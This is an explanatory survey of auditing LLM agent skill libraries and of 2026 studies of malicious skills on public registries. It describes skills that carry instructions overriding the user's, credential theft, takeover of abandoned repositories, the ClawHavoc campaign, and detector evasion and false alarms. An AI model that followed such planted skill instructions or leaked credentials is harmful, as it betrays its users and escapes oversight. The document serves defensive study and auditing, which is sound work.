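In this test, a model reads the task and writes skills for it without solving it. A fresh session of the same model then attempts the task with those skills. Some of the skills were wrong. One specified millimetres as the unit for the measurements in a 3D scan, and the agent followed it and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000.

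But bad skills can't explain the whole drop. The developers examined 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, and in 10 of them the agent never opened the skills, so the skills can hardly have made it fail. Claude Code wrote the skills and attempted the task in sessions that shared one trial, and the writing sometimes left no room for the task. The developers chose extreme cases, so these may not be typical. The test shows that this way of producing skills works badly, but it is weaker evidence of how good the skills were.

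Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents*, separated the two jobs more clearly. Their benchmark, SkillGenBench, has 187 tasks that depend on procedures found in code repositories or long documents. They used six models to write skills by each of five methods, then had one model, MiniMax-2.5, attempt every task with the resulting skills. The table gives the share of tasks it solved within three attempts, averaged over the six models that wrote the skills.

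| How the skills were written | Code repositories | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 13.8% | 23.4% |
| Simple prompt | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| EvoSkill | 10.8% | 23.2% |
| SkillNet | 12.5% | 21.4% |
| SkillCreator | 12.2% | 22.9% |
| SkillSeekers | 14.4% | 25.0% |

On average, only SkillSeekers beat the no-skill baseline on both kinds of task. The percentages are consistent with 123 repository tasks and 64 document tasks, so its lead was about one task in each group. Individual results varied widely. EvoSkill, the method of Alzubi and colleagues, solved about five more document tasks than the baseline when GPT-5 wrote the skills and about five fewer when Kimi K2.5 did. Of the 60 combinations of method, model and type of task, 23 beat the baseline, 29 fell below it and 8 matched it.

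These results don't transfer directly to Voyager or ASI, which write skills from their own successful runs. A model working from a manual has no working example and has to guess which parts will matter. EvoSkill was also at a disadvantage because Zhou and colleagues hid the test cases from every method, whereas in its original experiments EvoSkill could compare its failures with the correct answers.

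The benchmark's developers wrote a reference skill for each candidate task, revised it in response to the test results, and reworked or replaced tasks that still failed. Useful skills for these tasks were therefore possible to write, but unlike the generated skills, the reference skills benefited from repeated testing.

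## What can an auditor learn from a stored skill?

A stored skill is a file that someone can read, even if the agent never reuses it. In an *audit*, someone other than the agent examines what the agent can do, what it did and why, and the file covers only part of that.

Suppose a travel company learns that its agent has sent several customers to the wrong New York airport. An auditor would ask:

- What can the agent do with its stored skills?
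- Why did it choose this skill for this request?
- What did the skill do when it ran?
- Where did the skill come from?

The answers depend on what the agent stored.

| Stored item | What can the agent do? | Why this skill now? | What did it do? | Where did it come from? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text advice | The note suggests steps, but the model may take others | A log shows which notes were in the prompt, but not which one mattered | The run log shows each action, often with reasoning | The past runs behind the note, if the operator kept them |
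| Callable function | The code gives every step and branch, but the effect depends on the values and the page | The model's reasoning before the call, if it wrote any | A log shows the call and its values, and the steps inside if the software records them | The original run and the test that the function passed |
| Plan template | The template gives the main steps, and models choose the actions | The log shows the keyword that matched | The planner's messages and the actor's actions | The run from which a model removed names and numbers |
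| Recorded run | The recording gives the exact sequence and the values that can change | A schedule, a user's choice or a match with the request | The same sequence as before, with new values and results | The recording itself |

Plan templates give the clearest record of which stored skill was chosen. APC looks up templates by exact keyword, so a log can show that the small model turned a request into "book flight" and that this matched the template of that name, but not why the model chose that keyword. AWM puts all of a site's workflows in the prompt together, so a log shows that the agent had them but not which one it followed.

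### What a reviewer can do before a skill runs

An agent that plans from scratch makes its plan during the task, so nobody can review the plan beforehand unless the agent pauses. A stored skill exists before the agent uses it, so a reviewer can read, test and approve it in advance, and withdraw it later. In a similar comparison by Jiang and colleagues, a one-off plan gives an operator nothing to govern, whereas an operator can trace a skill's origin, restrict what it can access and decide how far to trust it.

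Testing is more useful when the behaviour is fixed. A reviewer can run a booking function on a page with a pop-up list of airports, a page with a sold-out flight and a page with an extra charge, and the function will follow the same instructions next month. Testing an agent that plans each task afresh only samples what the agent might do, because it may choose different steps next time.

One review also covers many runs. If 1,000 customers book through the same function, the auditor can read the function once and then check the values in each call, such as the destination and date. Without the function, the auditor would have 1,000 sequences of clicks to check. If someone edits the function, software can show the auditor which lines differ from the approved version, such as a new line that accepts travel insurance.

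An operator can withdraw a bad skill by deleting its file or restoring an earlier version, although a model could relearn the same fault from old runs. Lin and colleagues contrast this with training, since nobody can precisely undo a change to a model's weights.

All of these are arguments from design. They describe what a reviewer could do, not how many faults reviewers actually find.

Feng and colleagues go further and propose that an untrusted model record a task in a sandbox and a trusted one replay it. The user would review AgentRR's check functions and wouldn't need to understand the untrusted model. Feng and colleagues treat the check functions as the *trusted computing base*, security engineers' term for the parts of a system that must work correctly for the whole to be safe. Engineers try to keep those parts small enough to examine.

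Feng and colleagues claim that once a user has audited and accepted the checks, the agent is certain to meet the user's safety requirements. That claim is too strong, because a check for a valid airport code would still accept the wrong New York airport. If a model applies the check, the user has to trust that model too. The arrangement is still a promising way to limit what an untrusted model can do, but they haven't tested it.

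### Do skill files tell a reader enough?

Reviewing a skill before use works only if its file contains the information the reviewer needs. Wen (2026), in *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications*, searched 878 cybersecurity SKILL.md files for four kinds of information.

| Information in the file | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Inputs, tools or other requirements | 92.1% |
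| The kind of output to expect | 63.0% |
| Limits on what the skill covers | 51.4% |
| An example task, sample or expected result | 19.0% |
| All four | 2.3% |

If the four kinds of information were independent, about 5.7% of files would contain all four, so authors who supplied one kind often left out another. The percentages are approximate. Wen used fixed text patterns, such as headings containing "Scope" or "Example", and didn't check the results against a person's reading or test whether readers understood the files.

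Wen also looked at six skills that detect suspicious network traffic, to see whether a reader could set up a first test from the file alone. Only one file included a sample of the output. For the other five, the reader would have to open the accompanying code to find details such as the command to run or the names of the output fields. A professional auditor can do that, but many people who install a skill can't.

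A skill's description may also be wrong. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026) scanned 49,943 published skills and found at least one mismatch between description and behaviour in 80% of them, mostly because of poor documentation.

### A library of safety tools that a model audits

*Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a model can audit a growing library. The paper's system, EVOLVE, stores small Python functions that read a user's request and an agent's planned actions and return "True" if they detect a risk. When a new kind of risk appears, a model writes a function for it, or merges the new code into a similar function already in the library.

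EVOLVE runs the new tool in a sandbox, and then a model acting as auditor checks it for ten common code weaknesses, such as letting a user's text run as a command or writing private information to a log. If the model finds a weakness, it repairs the tool and checks it again. A tool that still fails after three rounds doesn't enter the library.

More than 20% of the tools that DeepSeek and GPT-4o first wrote had at least one of these weaknesses, even though the instructions had listed all ten and told the models to avoid them. A model made these judgments, so Yang and colleagues asked four security researchers who hadn't worked on EVOLVE to check samples without seeing the model's verdicts. For each of three benchmarks, the researchers examined 120 tools before repair and 120 after. The table shows the combined results.

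| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Tools examined | 360 | 360 |
| Flawed, in the researchers' judgement | 86 | 26 |
| Flawed tools that the model missed | 12 | 6 |
| Sound tools that the model flagged | 15 | 5 |

The share of flawed tools fell from 24% to 7%, so the audit helped. After repair, the model agreed with the researchers on 97% of tools, but a reviewer who passed every tool would have agreed with them on 93%. The model's miss rate is more informative: it missed 14% of the flawed tools before repair and 23% afterwards, although the second figure is based on only 26 tools. Of the 335 repaired tools that the model passed, 6 were flawed, or just under 2%.

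The same underlying model writes, audits and repairs the tools with different prompts, although Yang and colleagues call the audit independent. The researchers' blind check is therefore the strongest part of the evidence.

That check covered only the ten weaknesses, and a tool can avoid all ten but still fail to recognise the danger it was written to detect. One of the printed tools searches the agent's planned actions for phrases such as "remove audit trail". Its search pattern allows spaces and punctuation between the words but no letters, so it would miss "remove the audit trail". Anyone who can read search patterns could find this fault in a few minutes, which is a good argument for storing tools as code. The fault also shows why an auditor needs to ask what a tool is for, as well as whether its code is safe.

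Language models may be worse at auditing more complicated programs. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) reports that it is still difficult to find faults reliably with fully automated audits of smart contracts, which are programs that carry out transactions on a blockchain.

### A worked audit of `search_product`

The function that ASI wrote for searching a shop should be an easy case. It takes two values, `search_box_id` and `query`, and has three steps:

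```
click(search_box_id)
fill(search_box_id, query)
keyboard_press('Enter')
```

An auditor reading this function can see that it clicks on one element of the page, types text into it and presses Enter. It has no branches or loops, doesn't call any other stored skill and doesn't go on to click a "Buy" button. It also returns nothing and doesn't check whether any search results appeared, so a failed search may look the same as a successful one until the agent reads the page.

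But the code doesn't confirm that the element is a search box. The description specifies the identifier of a search field, yet the function accepts whatever the agent supplies. An identifier alone reveals little about the element. The example in the function's description uses 595, while the text workflows that Wang and colleagues print from the same site use 621, 565 and 473 for what appears to be the search box. To check a logged call, an auditor needs a copy of the page as it was at the time of the call.

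If the agent supplied the identifier of a newsletter sign-up box, the function would type "sony bluetooth headphones" there and press Enter, which might submit the form. Given the identifier of a delivery-address field, it could overwrite the customer's address.

An auditor can't tell from a stored skill's code when the agent will call it. A customer who asks "where are my headphones?" probably wants the status of an order, but an agent could call a product-search function instead. The auditor wouldn't find that mistake by reading the function, because its code would work as intended.

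ASI's admission check shows that the function worked at least once on a real task. An operator could keep the original run, the rewritten run and the model's verdict for an auditor to inspect. The original run is particularly important because ASI shortens the agent's reasoning before a model writes the function from it, and the shortened copy may leave out why the agent took a step.

Two changes would make the function easier to audit. It could read the element's type from the accessibility tree and stop if the element isn't a search field. The software could also log the page, the element's label, the search term and the version of the function at every call. An auditor could then reconstruct what happened, though not why the agent decided to search.

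### Reading every skill doesn't explain which one an agent will choose

An agent chooses among the skills in its library, so changing one skill can affect the use of another. Kang (2026) tested this in *SkillSeam* with small libraries in which he could change one feature at a time.

In one test, the library held a skill for recording expenses and an unrelated skill. The agent chose the expenses skill for all 32 requests. Kang then replaced the unrelated skill with one of equal length that did the same job as the expenses skill in different words. The agent chose this new skill for 15 of the 32 requests.

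Rewording a request without changing its meaning changed which skill was chosen in 8 of 16 pairs. For example, "record one personal expense" led to the original skill, while "log one personal purchase" led to the new one. A reviewer who had approved the original skill would have had no reason to look at it again, because its contents had not changed.

Vague descriptions caused more trouble. When Kang replaced clear conditions for using each skill with vague labels, the number of tasks with conflicting choices rose from 3 to 30 of the 32. Accuracy fell by only about 3 percentage points, or one task, so an operator who monitored only the success rate would probably have missed the problem. However, Kang had already introduced four other defects into that library, so vague labels might do less harm in a library without those defects.

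These tests are small, and Kang designed them to bring out the problem. In another test, he gave two skills overlapping responsibilities. When asked to look for a conflict, the agent reported one in 14 of 16 cases. On ordinary tasks, it departed from the intended division of work in only 3 of 32, which could be chance.

A reviewer should test skills together, which takes much longer than reading them one at a time. A library of n skills has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 300 skills make 44,850. The reviewer could use embeddings to find the pairs with the most similar descriptions and test those with reworded requests. The SKILL.md format makes this test fairly easy to set up, because the model has seen only the skills' names and descriptions when it decides which file to open.

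Just reading a large skill library once takes a long time. A skill of 5,000 tokens, the recommended maximum, takes about a quarter of an hour to read, so 300 of them would take nearly two working weeks, not counting their scripts. Libraries that agents write for themselves can also grow and change quickly. In one experiment, EVOLVE's library reached 84 tools after 252 cases, and each merge changed a tool that had already passed an audit. A larger library gives the reviewer more to check, although Kang found no steady decline in agents' accuracy between libraries of 4, 16 and 64 skills.

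### Checking whether an agent followed written advice

A reviewer who approves a text skill approves only its wording, which the model interprets anew on each run. An instruction such as "Choose a flight that suits the traveller" could lead to different bookings on different days. The auditor has to compare the instruction with the run log to judge whether the agent followed it.

People can do this with reasonable consistency if they have clear criteria. The developers of the benchmark in *Skill-Use* (2026) gave five annotators the user's request, the skill and a record of the run for each of 79 tasks. The annotators marked whether the agent had met each item on a list drawn up from the skill. On 100 items that all five had marked, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time. The developers also report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance:

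κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The reported value is 0.65, which implies that annotators would have agreed on 60% of items by chance. That level of agreement is fairly good, but two people still disagreed about one item in seven, even with a list to work from. An auditor who has only the phrase "a flight that suits the traveller" must first decide what counts as following it.

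### What a replay can prove

A recorded run lets an auditor examine a failure that might not happen again. If the travel company repeats a customer's request, the model may choose different steps and the website may show different flights.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes how to turn a recorded failure into a repeatable test. A developer marks each point where the agent calls a model, uses a tool or chooses which part of the program to run next, and the software saves the input and output at each one. A full replay returns the saved outputs instead of making the calls. A *cut-point replay* runs new code at the points the developer selects and returns saved outputs at the rest.

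One of their six test cases involves a request to trade about $1,000 of stock. The agent treated 1,000 as the number of shares, and the tool sold about $190,000 worth. The repair adds a limit on the value of a trade. To test it, Chronicle returns the model's original, mistaken instruction and then actually runs the trading tool. The test fails with the old tool and passes with the repaired one, which blocks the sale. A full replay couldn't test the repair because it would return the record of the old sale regardless of the new code.

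Cut-point tests gave the correct result in all six cases. Chawla and Koul then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", to see which the tests would catch.

- The tests caught 51 changes.
- Another 110 made no difference to the tool's decision on the recorded input, so no test built from these recordings could have caught them.
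- The remaining 31 affected details that the tests deliberately ignored, such as a status label.

None of the changes that the tests missed would have allowed the original mistake. A replay can therefore give strong evidence that a repair stops a particular failure, but much less evidence about other inputs. For example, the test of the $1,000 trade wouldn't show how the tool handles a different currency.

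Twenty full replays also produced identical results, but Chawla and Koul used simulated models that always gave the same output, so the setup largely guaranteed this. The method depends on careful marking, because an unmarked call runs again during the replay and may return something new. Chronicle also doesn't detect a change in the order of marked steps if each step still runs the same number of times.

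A replay also doesn't explain the original decision. It can show that the model's call specified 1,000 shares and that the tool executed it, but not why the model used shares instead of dollars. To find that out, the auditor needs the model's reasoning or further experiments with the request.

### Keeping a history of each skill

An auditor who finds a fault needs to know how it got into the library and which customers it affected. Lin and colleagues point out that tools agents write for themselves don't come with an outside record of this. The software therefore has to create one. Feng and colleagues propose storing each AgentRR experience with its creator, version, user ratings, audit status and usage statistics. An auditor would also want the runs the skill came from, the tests it passed and the later runs that used it.

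A version number for each skill isn't enough if skills can call one another, as they can in Voyager and ASI. Suppose a reviewer approves `book_flight`, which calls `choose_airport`. If someone later edits `choose_airport`, `book_flight` behaves differently even though its own code hasn't changed. The approval should cover the exact versions of both, and a change to either should prompt another review. Such reviews could be frequent in a system like Shi and colleagues', which repairs and merges skills as it runs.

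For text advice, the record should also include the model version. A reviewer may have tested a note with a model that always asks the user before choosing between airports. A newer model given the same note might choose without asking. These recommendations are again based on reasoning about system design, but the records would take much less storage than the full run logs.

### Is a stored skill easier to audit than a reasoning trace?

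An agent without a skill library leaves a run log containing the pages it read, the actions it took and often its reasoning at each step. If a skill is stored as text advice, the auditor can read that file as well as the log. A callable function replaces the reasoning between its steps with code that the auditor can read. A recorded run may replay without any new reasoning. The reasoning from the original run may still be available, but it concerns the earlier page and traveller.

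How much an auditor loses depends on how trustworthy the reasoning is. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that reasoning models often used a hint in a question without mentioning it in their written reasoning. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) examined agents that had learned from a skill during training and then worked without it in the prompt. In 46% of one agent's runs on a shopping benchmark, an audit by a model found passages that nothing in the prompt supported.

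Run logs are also too long for people to read in full. In that audit, the first model found no problem in 1,245 runs, which had 21,419 steps in total. A second model rechecked them all and disagreed about five, and people confirmed that the first model had missed something in each of the five. People also agreed with the first model on 255 of 260 passages it had flagged. This is good evidence that models can help with long logs, although two models could overlook the same problem, and people checked only samples and disagreements.

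Stored code is more useful than a reasoning trace when the fault is inside the skill. In the airport case, an auditor who reads the booking function can see that it types "New York" and never selects an airport. A trace might only record that the agent entered the destination. But if the agent called a working function for the wrong request, the function's code won't show the mistake, so the auditor needs the request, the list of available skills and whatever the model wrote before the call.

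The claim that skill libraries make agents easier to audit overall still rests on reasoning about their design, because no one seems to have published a direct test. Researchers could run one by planting the same faults in two agents, one with a skill library and one without, and giving auditors equal time to find them.

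## What have checks of publicly shared skills found?

Public registries offer the largest practical test so far of whether outsiders can audit stored skills. Almost anyone can publish on them, and during 2026 researchers and security companies searched them for malicious or carelessly written skills. Their estimates of the share of bad skills vary from about one in a thousand to nearly half of a registry, mostly because they counted different things.

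### How a shared skill reaches an agent

An author usually publishes a skill's folder on GitHub, and a registry helps other people find it. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes two registries. ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent, stores its own copy of each skill. Skills.sh only lists skills, and its installer downloads the files from GitHub. Once installed, a skill loads in stages like any other SKILL.md folder.

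When a registry only links to skills, the files a user downloads may differ from the ones somebody checked. Holzbauer and colleagues also found 121 listed skills that linked to seven abandoned GitHub repositories, which a stranger could have taken over. Users had downloaded one of these skills 2,032 times. The researchers reserved the account names so that nobody else could claim them, and advised the registries to distribute the files themselves.

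An auditor also has to read a skill's files together. Suppose a booking skill's instructions tell the agent to send the traveller's details, its settings give the address, and its script sends them. None of the three alone shows whether the details go to the airline or to someone who shouldn't have them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MALSKILLS*, make the same point with a troubleshooting skill that looks harmless until a reader combines its instructions, settings and code.

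Whole registries are too large to check by hand, so large surveys begin with software that picks out suspicious skills. SkillsMP, which lists skills from GitHub, had more than four million skill files by the time of a November study, *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026).

### 157 malicious skills among 98,380

In January 2026, Liu, Chen and colleagues collected 73,193 skills from the SkillsMP registry and 25,187 from the skills.rest registry for *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026). They narrowed these down in three steps.

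1. Software searched the instructions and scripts for 14 warning signs, such as code that reads passwords, and GPT-5.2 looked for instructions that try to override the user's. This left 4,287 candidates.
2. The researchers ran each candidate several times in an isolated container with a 60-second limit. They planted fake passwords as bait and recorded network connections and file access. In this test, 762 skills did something suspicious, such as sending a fake password to an outside address.
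3. Two researchers separately read the code and logs for all 762 and compared what each skill did with what its description promised. They counted a skill as malicious only if both thought this at least probable.

That left 157 confirmed skills, or 0.16%. "Confirmed" means that a skill behaved suspiciously in a test and two people judged the behaviour deliberate, whether or not it harmed anyone. Most of the 605 skills that failed the last step were legitimate tools, such as password managers and security-testing programs. One publisher made 85 of the 157, each posing as a different brand, so the rate depends heavily on what one person or group did that winter.

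Liu and colleagues report that their method is 99.6% precise. But they drew the malicious half of their test from the 157 skills they had labeled malicious, so the test couldn't reveal mistakes in those labels. They also treat the registries' removal of all 157 as independent confirmation, but this is weak evidence because a registry has little reason to keep a skill that researchers have reported as malicious.

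Yang and colleagues later rechecked the 157 skills, asking whether each was meant to compromise its user and whether it could do harm. They judged 95 malicious and 34 benign. The remaining 28 were either risky but not hostile, or unclear in purpose. Counting only the 95 lowers the rate to about 0.1%. The two groups of specialists disagreed about 62 of the 157 skills, so reading a whole skill evidently isn't enough to settle what its author intended.

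The true number could also be higher than 157, which Liu and colleagues call a lower bound because some harmful code may not have run during their test. They reviewed 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and judged that 93.2% contained such code, which would put the overall rate at about 4%. That estimate is hard to believe because the same review implies only about 200 legitimate security tools among all 4,130 candidates, yet the researchers had already found more than 300 among the 605 they rejected.

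### Where the 47% comes from

The highest figure, 46.8%, comes from the scanners ClawHub used, whose reports Holzbauer and colleagues collected in March 2026. VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs, flagged 36% of the skills it checked, and ClawHub's own scanner flagged 42%. The 46.8% is probably the share with a warning from at least one of them. Holzbauer and colleagues call these skills "malicious" in their abstract, but in the text they treat the warnings as reasons to look further.

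The share of skills counted as unsafe depends heavily on the definition. In the later paper *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) report the registry's verdicts on 67,453 skills at the end of May: 61.9% clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious. The paper comes from the foundation behind ClawHub and from NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners. "Suspicious" means that someone should review the skill before trusting it. For example, one suspicious skill by a well-known maintainer controls a Roku television device as intended, but also accepts commands through channels that its description doesn't properly disclose.

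Counting suspicious skills as malicious would raise ClawHub's rate from 0.3% to 38%, so a broader definition can account for nearly all of the gap. The 0.3% is already based on a broader definition than the one Liu and colleagues used, since it includes a tool that helps its user get past other websites' defences and may not harm the user. GPT-5.5 produced nearly all of these verdicts, and the published labels include no human judgements.

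The share of skills flagged also depends on how many scanners have to agree. Five scanners each checked the same 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 31% of them, but all five flagged only 0.12%.

Some figures have changed meaning as researchers repeated them. Wang and colleagues say the security company Snyk documented 1,467 malicious payloads on ClawHub. That number is 36.82% of the 3,984 skills Snyk analyzed, and Holzbauer and colleagues give 36.82% as the share with security weaknesses, including minor ones such as careless handling of passwords. In its *Technical Report* (2026), Snyk confirmed 76 malicious payloads by hand. It counted copies separately and did not review some of the flagged skills.

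| What the figure counts | Where | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings from the registry's scanners | ClawHub | 46.8% | Holzbauer and colleagues |
| "Suspicious" verdicts | ClawHub | 37.8% | Koc and colleagues |
| Payloads that people confirmed | Mainly ClawHub | 1.9% | *Technical Report* |
| "Malicious" verdicts | ClawHub | 0.3% | Koc and colleagues |
| Skills that a detector flagged and people confirmed | Seven registries | 0.27% | Wang and colleagues |
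| Skills that misbehaved in a test and failed a review | SkillsMP and skills.rest | 0.16% | Liu and colleagues |
| The same skills after a second review | SkillsMP and skills.rest | 0.1% | Yang and colleagues |

Different definitions don't explain all the variation in the table, since the registries and dates differ too. But every figure based on a judgement of malice is below 2%.

Holzbauer and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms by checking whether a flagged skill fitted the GitHub project around it. For example, a skill that reads passwords is less worrying in a project for managing passwords. Only 15 of 2,887 flagged cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious. This figure isn't comparable with the 46.8% that the abstract sets beside it, because it covers only skills that two scanners had already flagged and leaves out ClawHub, whose skills have no GitHub project to compare with. The evidence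 that the cleared skills were safe is also weak, because two reviewers examined only 18 of the projects. They found all 18 benign.

### Careless skills outnumber hostile ones

A skill can expose a user's credentials (passwords, access keys and similar secrets) even if its author meant no harm. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on SkillsMP. The researchers took a random tenth of the 170,226 skills there in February, searched their text and code for signs of a leak, and ran the flagged skills with fake credentials. Three reviewers then classified the results.

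They found leaks in 520 of the 17,022 skills, or 3.1%. Of these, 437 were careless and 83 were hostile. The hostile skills make up 0.49% of the sample, compared with the 0.19% that Liu and colleagues confirmed on the same registry a month earlier. The registry had more than doubled between the two studies and the tests differed, so the higher percentage doesn't show that attacks were increasing. The two studies share several authors.

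Debugging messages caused nearly three-quarters of the careless leaks. A developer fixing a program may have it print an access key to check that the key has loaded. In an ordinary program, the key appears on the developer's own screen. An agent's software feeds printed output into the model's prompt, so the model can repeat the key in a reply. The output could also end up in the run logs that an auditor needs.

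Reviewers had to read the text and code together to detect 76.3% of the leaks. For example, a script that sends a key to a service's server may be fine if the description names that service, but a leak if it doesn't.

Chen and colleagues describe 89.6% of the leaked credentials as immediately exploitable. Their test used fake credentials, so it shows that skills would expose a secret but doesn't show that strangers could use the secrets already in the files. Holzbauer and colleagues searched 238,180 skills for credentials that still worked and found 12.

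SkillsMP removed all 83 hostile skills after the researchers reported them, and developers fixed 91.6% of the cases where they had written a credential into the files. But the deleted credentials survived in more than 50 copies that other people had already made of the projects.

### How well do detectors work?

Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance with a score called F1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

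P is the share of flagged skills that are malicious, and R is the share of malicious skills that the detector flags. A perfect detector scores 1 on both.

Wang and colleagues' detector, MalSkills, traces how information moves between a skill's instructions, settings and scripts. On 200 real skills, it scored 0.93 and flagged 5% of the harmless ones. They then ran it on 150,108 skills from seven registries, and it flagged 620. People confirmed 400 of these as malicious, leaving about a third unconfirmed.

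MalSkills raised at most 220 false alarms in that larger collection, whereas a 5% false-alarm rate would have produced about 7,500. The harmless skills in the 200-skill test were therefore probably much harder to judge than ordinary ones. Nobody knows how many malicious skills MalSkills missed among the 149,488 it passed.

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors on a wider range of skills, with 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones. Software generated most of the malicious skills, and the researchers kept only those that did harm in a closed test environment. The best detector designed for skills scored 0.886. It caught 98.4% of skills with malicious code but did much worse when the harm was in the written instructions.

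The choice of test skills can change how detection tools rank. VirusTotal's detection rate varied by 66 percentage points depending on which malicious skills Guo and colleagues counted, and the tool moved from near the bottom of the ranking to the top when they used only skills found in public. Those 703 skills were very similar, and 81% came from two accounts. Yang and colleagues removed duplicates, which left 193 skills, and judged 148 of them malicious.

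SkillLite detects malicious skills using small models that an operator can run privately. Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLLITE*, report scores of 0.905 on *MalSkillBench* and 0.966 on a second benchmark, at under 30 seconds per skill. It scored 0.807 on the skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed as malicious. Part of that drop may come from the labels, because Yang and colleagues judged 34 of those skills benign, and a detector that correctly passed them would lose points.

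Yang and colleagues give the most useful comparison because they checked the labels of publicly shared skills and ran six detectors on the same 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. The table shows each detector with the model that gave it the best F1 score.

| Detector | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own fixed rules | 7.4% | 0% |
| skillscan-security (fixed rules) | 85.1% | 50.4% |
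| skill-scanner (Cisco), with Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| SkillSpector (NVIDIA), with GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent), with GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 8.5% |
| skill-vetter, with Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% |

The best check overall, skill-vetter, is a skill: a written procedure that a coding agent follows to review other skills. No registry in the study used it. Its results depend on the model that runs it, as with other text skills. It flagged 30.8% of benign skills when run with GPT-5.4 instead of Qwen3.6.

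Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. If a share b of skills is malicious, and a detector flags a share r of malicious skills and f of benign ones, the chance that a flagged skill is malicious is

rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

With skill-vetter's rates and b = 0.16%, this comes to 2.3%, or about one flagged skill in 43. The MalSkills results suggest that false alarms may be less common on ordinary skills, but some deployed scanners raise many. SkillSpector recommended against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub skills in Yang and colleagues' survey. Users who see that advice on nearly half of skills will probably learn to ignore it.

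Many false alarms occur because a skill for an online service has to read the user's access key and send it to that service. A scanner that doesn't check who receives the key can mistake this for theft. The maintainers of *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), a library for researchers, traced 28 of their 34 critical warnings to three rules that flag this combination. They have an interest in clearing their own skills, but Yang and colleagues found the same problem across detectors.

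A low false-alarm rate depends partly on the test and doesn't show how many malicious files a detector misses. *SkillGate* flagged only 1.13% of 1,500 benign files, but it caught 77% of malicious ones, fewer than most detectors in the table. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports no false alarms on 270 harmless skills, but cautions that these were generated by software and that real skills would be a harder test.

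In most cases where skill-vetter missed a malicious skill, the model had found the harmful part and then dismissed it. A person reading the detector's notes might catch some of these skills, so registries have a reason to publish the notes as well as the verdict.

### What registries and public bodies did in 2026

By November, ClawHub ran three detectors on its skills and skills.sh used three commercial services. Yang and colleagues list no scanner for SkillsMP or skills.rest, the two registries where Liu and colleagues had found all their malicious skills in January. Both registries had removed the skills researchers reported, but that doesn't prevent new malicious skills from being added.

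On ClawHub, a language model reads the scanners' findings and information about where the skill came from, then issues the registry's verdict. Koc and colleagues argue that no single scanner should decide, because only one of three scanners flagged 81.9% of the skills that received any warning. ClawHub had also proposed signing skills but hadn't started by the time of the paper. A signature would let users check that a file hadn't changed since its review, but not whether the review was right.

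In February, researchers uncovered a campaign called ClawHavoc on ClawHub. The security company Koi first counted 341 malicious skills among 2,857 and later raised the total to 824. Ou and colleagues cite a March statement by Cisco that the campaign made up roughly 20% of the registry. A total of 824 would be about 20% of a registry of 4,000 skills, but ClawHub had 18,412 by 9 March, which would put the share at about 4.5%.

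Ou and colleagues also report that in June CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, described a separate case in which a fake skill called "DeepSeek-Claw" tricked developers and agents into running a harmful installation.

### Skills that an agent writes for itself

The rates of malicious skills are weak evidence about libraries such as Voyager's or ASI's, because an agent that saves its own work has no outside publisher trying to deceive it. A stranger's instructions can still enter its library if the agent learns from a web page or rewrites a public skill.

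The findings on carelessness are more relevant. Chen and colleagues saw signs of AI-assisted development in 72% of the cases where a skill's files contained a credential. They don't report how common those signs were in other skills, so this doesn't prove that models are more careless than people. But the finding is consistent with EVOLVE, whose model-written tools often had security weaknesses at first. A system that records its own runs may also save a password when it records a login.

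Registry scanners are also poorly suited to this setting because they are designed to detect malicious code rather than mistakes. Even a perfect malware detector would pass a booking function that always picks the wrong New York airport.

An operator who keeps the history of a skill their agent wrote has better evidence about it than a registry has about a stranger's skill, which often comes with only its files and a project page. But a public skill may have thousands of users who can report problems, while a private skill may have no reader except the agent, which can rewrite it at any time.

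An operator can cheaply scan every new skill before it enters the library. With Qwen3.6, skill-vetter took 78 seconds and cost about a tenth of a cent per skill. But none of these studies tested a detector on skills that agents had saved from their own ordinary work, so detectors' error rates on such skills are unknown.
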